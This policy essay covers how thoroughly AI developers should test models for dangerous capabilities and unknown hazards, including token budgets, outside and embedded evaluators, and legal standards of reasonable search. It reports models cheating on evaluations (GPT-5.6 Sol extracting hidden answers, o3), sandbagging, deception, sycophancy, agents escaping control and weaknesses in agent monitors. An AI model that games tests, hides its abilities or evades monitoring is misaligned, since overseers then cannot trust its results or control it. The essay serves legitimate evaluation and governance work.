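AISI has found some of the largest effects in simulated attacks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model has to take over an imitation corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With up to 100 million, it completed about 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

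A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. A developer that tested only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated what the later one could do, even though both had the same name.

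The number of attempts also matters. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries, and one that succeeds 6 times in 10 has a 99 per cent chance. However, AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Against a real company, a model that failed on its first attempt might not get a second.

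In AISI's tests, no model finished "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could do it. Such limits affect the longest tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. In AISI's shorter cyber tests, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours 80 per cent of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Raising the limit to 50 million increased that length to about 14 hours. AISI keeps the lower limit for some tests so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the results from the higher limit.

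### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one test

More effort does not always establish what a model can do. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task did not allow, and in one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

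METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success, and to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, if it discarded those attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The model therefore looks either ordinary or far ahead of its rivals, depending on how METR treats cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

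Running the same tasks again might narrow each interval, but which of the three to use depends on the hazard. If the developer wants to know whether the model could do a week of honest engineering, an answer it got by cheating is no evidence that it could. If the worry is that the model will get round barriers to its goal, cheating is evidence of that behaviour, and counting it as failure hides it. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Learning how the model performs when it has no shortcut would require tasks without the bugs.

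METR still concluded, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. That conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own scores, which an outside test is supposed to check. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

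### Matching the expected misusers

A developer could aim to do as well as the people it expects to misuse the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) suggests comparing such people by their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power.

This works fairly well for a model kept behind an interface. The developer decides which tools users get, whether they can fine-tune the model and how much they can spend, and it can see what they do. But it must not assume that an unskilled criminal has a small budget, because buying more tokens takes no skill. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) reports that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always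 less than $60.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that testers may lack the expertise and creativity of real malicious actors. The standard also omits hazards that involve no misuse. A hospital might leave a model working on its booking system for days, using far more tokens than a thief would buy. For these hazards, the developer would have to match the effort of its most demanding customers instead.

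If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can download the model and run it without supervision. The developer cannot limit users' tools or spending, and cannot withdraw the model later. The expected misusers include governments, well-funded gangs and people who will have better methods in two years. In practice, the developer would have to match the best outside users at bringing out what the model can do. The same applies to a closed model if someone could plausibly steal its weights.

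### Matching the best outside users

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields, and this result contributed to the decision to publish. The test was a serious attempt to anticipate what outsiders could do with the model, but it shows only what one company's researchers achieved at one time, and outsiders can keep improving the model for years.

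The developer of a closed model has an advantage over users because it can fine-tune the model and test it without safeguards. If a customer or an academic later gets a better result than the developer did, the developer has evidence that its own elicitation was too weak, and it can restrict access while it tests again.

It would probably be too strict for the law to require a developer to get as much out of its model as the best outside user could. In Dugmore, the court did not find the hospital negligent for lacking the insight of one exceptional dermatologist, and in Allison the question was what a suitable expert would probably have noticed. By analogy, a developer would not be at fault just because one brilliant user got more out of its model. The argument for the higher standard is much stronger when the developer publishes the model's weights, because it cannot then correct its mistake.

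Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model with the best tools that users have built for closed models of similar strength. Users have often spent months building such tools by the time an open model reaches the same level. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

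### Continuing until the score stops rising

A third standard ignores who the users are and requires the developer to add effort until it makes no difference. To apply it, someone has to decide what counts as no difference. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score $y$ is still rising at the largest budget tested, $C$:

$$g = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They treat the curve as having levelled off if $g$ is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling of the budget must add less than about 0.3 points.

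This rule is demanding. AISI ran each of its 71 short cyber tasks five times, so one extra success among the 355 runs adds 0.28 percentage points. If two runs succeed only in the second half of the budget, the score is still rising. The scores of all ten models AISI tested on these tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks, though the gains eventually shrank. AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its cyber tasks raised the success rate by about the same amount. If that continued, each equal gain would take twice as many extra tokens as the last, and a developer that followed the rule literally might never finish testing.

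The curve can also level off too early. HealthBench scores levelled off with more tokens but not with more attempts. Training can also flatten the curve. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that models trained to answer within a fixed budget gained less from a larger one afterwards. In that case the curve is flat because of how the developer trained the model, and somebody who could retrain it might get more out of it.

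It would be more useful to ask whether further effort could change the decision. Suppose a model breaks into 20 of the 50 practice networks with 10 million tokens per attempt, and into two more each time the budget doubles. Suppose also that the developer must strengthen its safeguards if the model can break into 30. On that trend, the model would reach 30 after five doublings, at 320 million tokens per attempt. At AISI's prices, one such attempt would cost roughly $60 to $400, which many criminals could afford, so the developer should install the stronger safeguards or run the larger test. If the trend pointed to a cost of $50m per attempt, the developer could reasonably stop testing, at least where ordinary criminals are the concern. If gains shrink as the budget grows, this extrapolation will overstate what the model can do, which errs on the side of safety.

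For a closed model, the developer can stop at the largest budget that misusers could plausibly afford, and test again as tokens become cheaper. For published weights, it would also have to test with fine-tuning and the best available tools, and allow a margin for what others will add. In both cases, a score that is still rising with budget suggests that the tests have not yet brought out everything the model can do, but how far the developer has to search depends on who is likely to use the model.

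### Cost

Automated tests often cost little. At $10 a run, 355 runs cost $3,550, which no frontier developer could call grossly disproportionate to the risk of missing a serious cyber ability. Cost is a stronger objection to week-long tasks that use billions of tokens, and to work that needs scarce specialists, such as building a good scaffold or judging whether a biological answer is right.

Developers can also spend less on repeated runs without learning less. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that keeps running tests where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is already stable. But if the set-up is poor, even a precise score will understate what the model can do. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice for evaluators with little money. By analogy with HSE's approach, an evaluator's lack of money would not excuse the developer, which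 could pay for the computing itself.

### Improvements that others make after release

Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 that new scaffolds and extra computing after release make it hard to assess a model's risk in advance. Developers have known since at least 2023 that such improvements arrive regularly and can be large, so they can take general precautions even though they can't test for techniques that don't exist yet. Under Baker, a developer might well escape blame for failing to foresee a particular technique.

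A developer could leave a safety margin by setting safeguards as if it had trained the model with five times the computing power, since Davidson and colleagues found that most enhancements improve a model at least as much as that would. Several enhancements together might add more, so the figure is a starting point. A developer that keeps its model closed could use a smaller margin and test again whenever better tools appear, but one that publishes the weights has to allow for the whole margin before release.

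### Models that hold back

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Giving it more tokens would not help, because it would still underperform, and the flat curve would look like a genuine limit on its ability. Fine-tuning is the best available response, given how well it worked on the password-locked models. But researchers had trained those models to hide their abilities, and a model that held back without such training might be harder to unlock. Outside evaluators also need the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed model, and by the time public weights let them do it freely, the developer can no longer withhold the model.

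METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers cannot tell whether a model is hiding misbehaviour from an ordinary evaluation before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

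A developer can still compare a model's score with the score it expected. In the earlier example, the developer forecast from its previous models that the next one would break into about 37 of the fifty networks. If the new model broke into only 12, then until the developer could explain the gap, it should choose safeguards for a model that can break into 37.

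## How much open-ended and outside testing to do

However much effort testers put into the fifty practice networks, they learn only how good the model is at breaking into networks. They would not learn that it changes passwords in a hospital booking system, because nobody set it that task. Finding such hazards takes open-ended red-teaming. Developers have also begun to let outsiders look for hazards, since people who did not build a model may search in different places.

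When a developer checks for a listed hazard, it writes down the tasks, the budget for each attempt and the score that would call for stronger safeguards, and it stops once it has the model's score. An open-ended search has no such stopping point. If a team finds nothing new in its second fortnight, there may be no more hazards to find, or the team may have run out of ideas, and it can't easily tell which.

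Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. The developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid stepping on those it can't yet detect. They found that companies' safety frameworks did best at the first task and largely ignored the last. They contrast this with the oil industry, which counts a risk as "known" only once somebody has documented it, along with a plan to reduce it or a manager's decision to accept it. Investigations of accidents and near misses are meant to turn unknown risks into known ones, and open-ended red-teaming is meant to do the same before anything goes wrong.

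### Running an open-ended exercise

For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. It asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack its safeguards. They worked on successive versions from early March to late June. Ten people tried an early version, and by the end 65 were using the model through a phone app, as customers would.

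GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and on rare occasions it imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Few people would have listed that as a hazard beforehand. OpenAI added a check that blocks any voice it has not approved, and used testers' findings to build repeatable tests.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call OpenAI's account of that exercise a good foundation. They wrote the framework for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The framework calls for every developer to do extensive open-ended red-teaming with both its own staff and outsiders. It says the testers need a systematic method, relevant expertise, and enough time, resources and access to the model, and that the developer must promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings.

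If the testers find something serious, Campos and colleagues want the developer to analyse it in stages. The developer might start with a fishbone diagram, which works back from a harm to its possible causes, and study the problem more thoroughly as the evidence that it matters gets stronger. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. A risk assessment might assume that a model can help make a biological weapon only with knowledge from its training. A model that can read many papers during a conversation could help without that knowledge, so the developer would have to redo the assessment. The testers would have found a new route to a hazard already on the list.

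Campos and colleagues also suggest doing as much as possible before the final training run, including writing the scenarios, setting the thresholds and predicting which safeguards the model will need. That leaves measuring the model against the thresholds and open-ended red-teaming for the period between training and release. A developer that leaves everything until the end will probably cut the open-ended work first, because nobody can point to a specific test it skipped.

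### What planned tests have missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later admitted this was the wrong decision. The open-ended testing had worked, but it did not protect users because OpenAI did not act on what it found.

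In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when its researchers let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with few instructions, the conversations nearly always turned to consciousness and often ended in spiritual language. Nobody had trained the model to do this. The behavior seems harmless, but no planned test would have looked for it, and the same method might reveal one that matters.

Testers can also find unlisted behaviour in the records of an ordinary test. In April 2025, METR measured how long a task OpenAI's o3 could do and found that the model had cheated in 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts.

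Outsiders have found flaws in developers' safeguards too. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research reported in October, described earlier, also took three weeks' work by one person from each organisation.

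These cases show that open-ended and outside testing can find things that a company's planned tests miss, but not how often, because exercises that find nothing rarely get much publicity.

### What developers promise

SaferAI's researchers have also scored developers' published safety frameworks against the standard that Campos and colleagues set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Looking for unknown risks makes up a fifth of the first group, or 5 per cent of the total. Of that share, 70 per cent is for the company's own search and 30 per cent for outside testers'.

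To score well, a company had to commit to a dedicated search for unknown risks before release. It also had to say how much time, access and expertise the testers would have, and why that was enough.

| Company | Own search | Outside search | Weighted score for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| The other nine, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

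A score of 10 per cent means that the company barely acknowledged the subject. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. None of the 12 companies committed not to interfere with evaluators' findings. Meta scored much higher, 63 per cent, on looking for new risks after release, so its framework relies on finding unlisted hazards once people are using the model.

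This gap barely affects the overall scores. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, although both scored zero for unknown risks. A perfect score there would have added only 5 points. The authors chose the weights, and a critic could reasonably argue for giving unknown risks more weight, since a hazard that nobody has identified is neither analysed nor treated.

The zeros don't prove that the companies never search, because Stelling and colleagues marked published promises, not practice. OpenAI therefore got no credit for its GPT-4o exercise, and Anthropic got none for the open-ended red-teaming it described in 2022. Stelling and colleagues also marked the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. SaferAI wrote the standard it marked against and helped G42 write its framework, though G42 scored only 7 per cent, which doesn't suggest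 much favouritism.

A company may also have a legal reason to promise little. California can fine developers up to $1m for each breach of their own frameworks, and a promise to look for unknown hazards is hard to define and easy to break. By analogy with Allison, though, leaving out the promise would not excuse a developer in a British court.

### Days, hours and testers

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that the company had cut testing from months to days. Its sources said that testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for the upcoming o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

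OpenAI replied that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR said it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would bring out better performance from the model.

OpenAI's reply is fair for listed hazards, because a computer can run overnight a fixed set of tasks that once took a team weeks. It is weaker for open-ended work, where a tester needs time to notice something odd, think about what might cause it and try again. If the GPT-4 tester was right about the two months, a week of testing would have missed those capabilities unless somebody had already written tests for them.

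Developers sometimes publish how many hours they spent on testing. In August 2025, OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5 with partners that included AISI. That is about two and a half years' work for one person, but much of it concerned biological and chemical weapons, which were already on the list of hazards. Readers can learn little from a total that doesn't separate listed from unlisted hazards about how hard anyone looked for unlisted ones.

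Three outside exercises from 2026 can be compared by size.

| Exercise | Testers | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced in November | 6 | 4 months | About 104 |

The first two exercises were tiny, and both found new flaws. If a tester costs $20,000 a week, an invented but generous figure, the first cost $60,000. In the earlier worked case, where missing a hazard costs $8bn, a developer that counted benefits at ten times their value could refuse to spend $60,000 only if the chance of finding the hazard was below about one in 1.3 million. By analogy with the British test, no frontier developer could call work on that scale grossly disproportionate. Any disproportionate burden from more outside testing would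 have to come from delay, the shortage of testers or the risk of giving them access.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testing used to mean briefly trying a nearly finished model before release. METR once did even this only through informal pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three problems with testing only the final version of a model. Some of the worst hazards may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many hazards depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, says that testing the final version could not have prevented the attack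 on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo's work had already shown that testing earlier can help. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the underlying problem before releasing the model.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping control. The companies gave METR more private information and editorial independence than in earlier work, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

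In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord agreeing to use independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November, have narrower tasks:

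- Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
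- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's task is the closest to an open-ended search. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This gives the work a clear end and makes the results easy to report. But an evaluator who tests only those claims is limited to the hazards the developer has listed. For example, no company would claim that its model leaves hospital passwords alone unless it had already thought of the problem.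 A broad claim, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, leaves more room to find unexpected hazards, because the evaluator has to read what the models did.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. According to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

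OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the restrictions matter more for unlisted hazards than for listed ones. An assessor can check a claim about a listed hazard from training records, but the first sign of an unlisted one may be a passing remark, as it was when testers told OpenAI that its flattering model felt off.

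Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

### What a second team adds

In the earlier example of two red teams, the first found 20 hazards and the second added 5. The developer could have given the first team more time instead. Which option is better depends on whether the first team missed those 5 hazards by chance or would never have found them.

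Suppose the first team in the worked case has the blind spot described earlier, so that it never catches half of the possible hazards. After one clean round, a 5.3 per cent chance of the hazard remains, and another $100m round by the same team is worth nothing. A round by a second team with an even chance of catching what the first cannot is worth 0.053 × 0.5 × $8bn, or about $211m. If the second team has the same training and would catch only a tenth of what the first misses, its round is worth about $42m. The developer would then have to run the round if safety benefits are weighted ten to one against costs, but not if the two are weighted equally.

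In 2024, Anthropic invited outsiders to find a single method that would defeat a prototype safeguard on every question in a forbidden set. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version, which refused fewer harmless requests, on the open web for a week. About 340 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one found such a method. The second group may have brought new ideas, or the revision may have weakened the safeguard. Nobody can tell these explanations apart, because the first group never tried the revised version.

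The stress tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring have a similar gap. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities, but to estimate how many remained, the companies would also have needed a list that their own staff compiled without seeing the outsiders' results. Keeping two teams apart until both have finished takes almost no effort.

A second team can also help a developer decide when to stop. Suppose the first team finds 12 new hazards in its first week, 6 in its second and 3 in its third. If the number kept halving, that team would find only about 3 more with the same methods, however long it continued. If a second team with a different background then finds 4 new hazards in its first week, the search was less complete than the first team's results suggested. A sensible rule would be to continue until a fresh team, working separately, finds nothing serious that the earlier teams missed.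 No regulator has adopted such a rule for AI, and a developer would still have to watch for new hazards after a limited release.

### Secrecy, security and the shortage of testers

Outside evaluators are most useful when they can see everything and report what they find, but companies have reasons to resist both. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

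Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports. Under Apollo's agreement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

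A developer that keeps a finding secret can still fix its own model, but other developers can't add the hazard to their lists. Hazards that one company has already found are the easiest for others to look for.

Giving outsiders access also creates a risk of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. The theft of an unreleased model is a different hazard from the ones the evaluators are looking for, so by analogy with HSE's scaffolding example, the developer should control it separately. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors working in a secure environment on the company's premises. If such controls work, the risk of theft is a poor reason to refuse access.

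The shortage of testers is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. CNBC describes a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled way of paying for their work. Funding may be easier to find, since METR raised commitments of about $71m in six months. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's work at Anthropic that a team of six cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people have to choose what to read, but the three-week stress tests suggest that even a small sample can turn up real flaws.

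Larger firms could supply more people, but they often have other business with developers. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which is paying for its evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that hopes for more consulting work may meet those criteria and still hesitate to report bad news.

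METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can check one company for a hazard it found at the other. The proposed ban on working for two developers would prevent this. But if METR has a blind spot, both companies' outside searches will share it. Developers could reduce that problem by using specialist evaluators only for work that requires them, such as examining training runs and monitoring systems, and recruiting far more widely for the rest. For example, a hospital clerk who uses a booking system every day could notice that a language model had changed somebody's password without knowing how to evaluate the model.

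## When a missed hazard shows that the search was too limited

Suppose a hospital clerk reports, six weeks after release, that the model has been changing passwords in the booking system. The developer had searched for hazards but missed this one. That alone does not prove it searched too little, because good searches also miss hazards. In the worked case, three rounds of the better test would still miss one hazard in eight, so a developer facing 40 such hazards should expect to miss about five.

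To show that the search fell short, a critic has to establish four things:

1. A hazard appeared.
2. A further search would probably have found it.
3. That search was reasonably practicable at the time.
4. The developer did not carry it out.

This is close to the reasoning in Allison, except that cost also counts when the search would go beyond a suitable and sufficient assessment. This reasoning shows only that the search was inadequate, so an injured person would also have to prove that the inadequacy led to the injury.

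The critic must describe the further search in terms that made sense before anyone knew the answer. After the clerk's report, anyone can propose a test that connects the model to a booking system and watches the passwords. That test might cost $10,000 and would almost certainly have found the problem. But if the developer could have imagined 5,000 equally likely problems with other software, testing for all of them would have cost $50m. The developer should be judged on whether it should have run all those tests, or used a broader method that covered the same ground more cheaply. If it already knew that hospitals had connected its last model to booking systems, this problem was more likely than the others, and the $10,000 test was an obvious one to run.

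A search can also be inadequate when no hazard has appeared, for example if the developer skipped an obvious test.

### The usual defences

A developer that says nobody could have known about a hazard is claiming that a further search would not have found it. Sometimes that is true, as with the geological fault in Marshall v Gotham. Often the developer can show only that nobody did know. London Underground was in that position and lost. The defence needs evidence that no competent method available at the time would have been likely to find the hazard.

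A developer that missed a hazard may argue that everyone tested the same way. Common practice is some evidence of what was reasonably practicable, but courts do not treat it as conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tug owners commonly did without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The case suits hazard searches well because a radio, like a search, only warns of a danger, and someone must then act on the warning. British law takes a similar approach after Kennedy. The defence is stronger if the practice follows an official standard, as it did in Baker, but HSE has set none for testing frontier models.

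A developer that says it ran out of time admits that it did not do the search and claims that it could not reasonably have done so. Time does count under Edwards, but the developer would have to say what it would have sacrificed by searching for another fortnight and compare that with the risk. A launch date that it chose is very weak evidence that it could not have waited. The defence is stronger when delay is itself dangerous. For example, a developer fixing a flaw that criminals are already exploiting might be right to release the fix after a day's testing.

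Some developers will say that they looked for the hazard, as London Underground could have said. They have to show that their tests could have revealed it.

### Hindsight

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants were given the same evidence but told that a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A procedure meant to correct the bias made no significant difference.

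The same bias could greatly change how much searching a court thinks a developer owed. Suppose the developer in the worked case had good reason to put the chance of the hazard at 1 per cent. With the better test, it would owe no rounds if cost and benefit counted equally, and three if benefit counted ten times as much as cost. A court that knew the hazard was real might decide that the chance had been 10 per cent, and so expect three rounds with equal weighting and six with the ten-to-one weighting.

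It is best to judge the search only on evidence from before the harm, such as the developer's list of hazards, its testers' comments and published research. An inspector could also give an independent tester the file as it stood at release and ask what else needed doing, without revealing what went wrong. That would not work for a famous incident, because every competent tester would already know what happened.

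Old warnings are also easy to misjudge, because it becomes clear only afterwards which ones mattered. If staff handled 500 similar alerts in a month and one was serious, the relevant cost is that of following up all 500. At two days each, and the earlier figure of $20,000 a week for a specialist, that is $4m. A frontier developer could probably afford that, but it is far more than the $8,000 it would have cost to follow up only the serious alert.

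A missed hazard can still be evidence that the search was too limited. Suppose an inspector knows nothing about a search and thinks it equally likely that the developer ran three good rounds, which together miss a hazard one time in eight, or one weak round, which misses it nine times in ten. If the search missed a hazard, the chance that it was the weak one rises from 50 to 88 per cent. A developer that ran the three good rounds can rebut that inference with records of them.

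### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update also made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company runs before releasing an update. Automated tests cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff do "vibe checks", in which they talk to the model at length. The safety tests that can block a release concentrate on malicious users, though they include questions about suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those for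 the old one.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI also had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers worried more about a change in the model's tone and style.

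All four steps of the argument seem to hold here. The hazard appeared, and OpenAI could have listed it beforehand, since its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic researchers had published tests for it by 2023. A test would probably have worked, because the change was large enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within two days of the full release. Suppose the old version endorsed a user's bad plan in 10 per cent of test conversations and the new one in 30 per cent. With 200 conversations for each version, that gap would be about five times the typical variation due to chance. Testing would have taken a few hundred conversations and perhaps delayed a routine update by a few days.

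The trial with users could not have filled the gap. People often like being flattered, so a more sycophantic model could get better ratings. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably contributed to the problem. The trial therefore measured roughly what the training had encouraged, so good ratings were no evidence that the hazard was absent.

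The testers who said the model felt slightly off had found something, although they could not say what. Suppose testers are four times as likely to make such a remark when something is seriously wrong as when nothing is. The remark then raises a 10 per cent chance of a hazard to 31 per cent, which makes another round of testing worth about three times as much as before. OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them and spent a few days testing for that, although it describes its choice as one between releasing the update and withholding it because of subjective remarks.

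OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Its later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits the promise to block releases over behaviour.

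### The attack on Hugging Face

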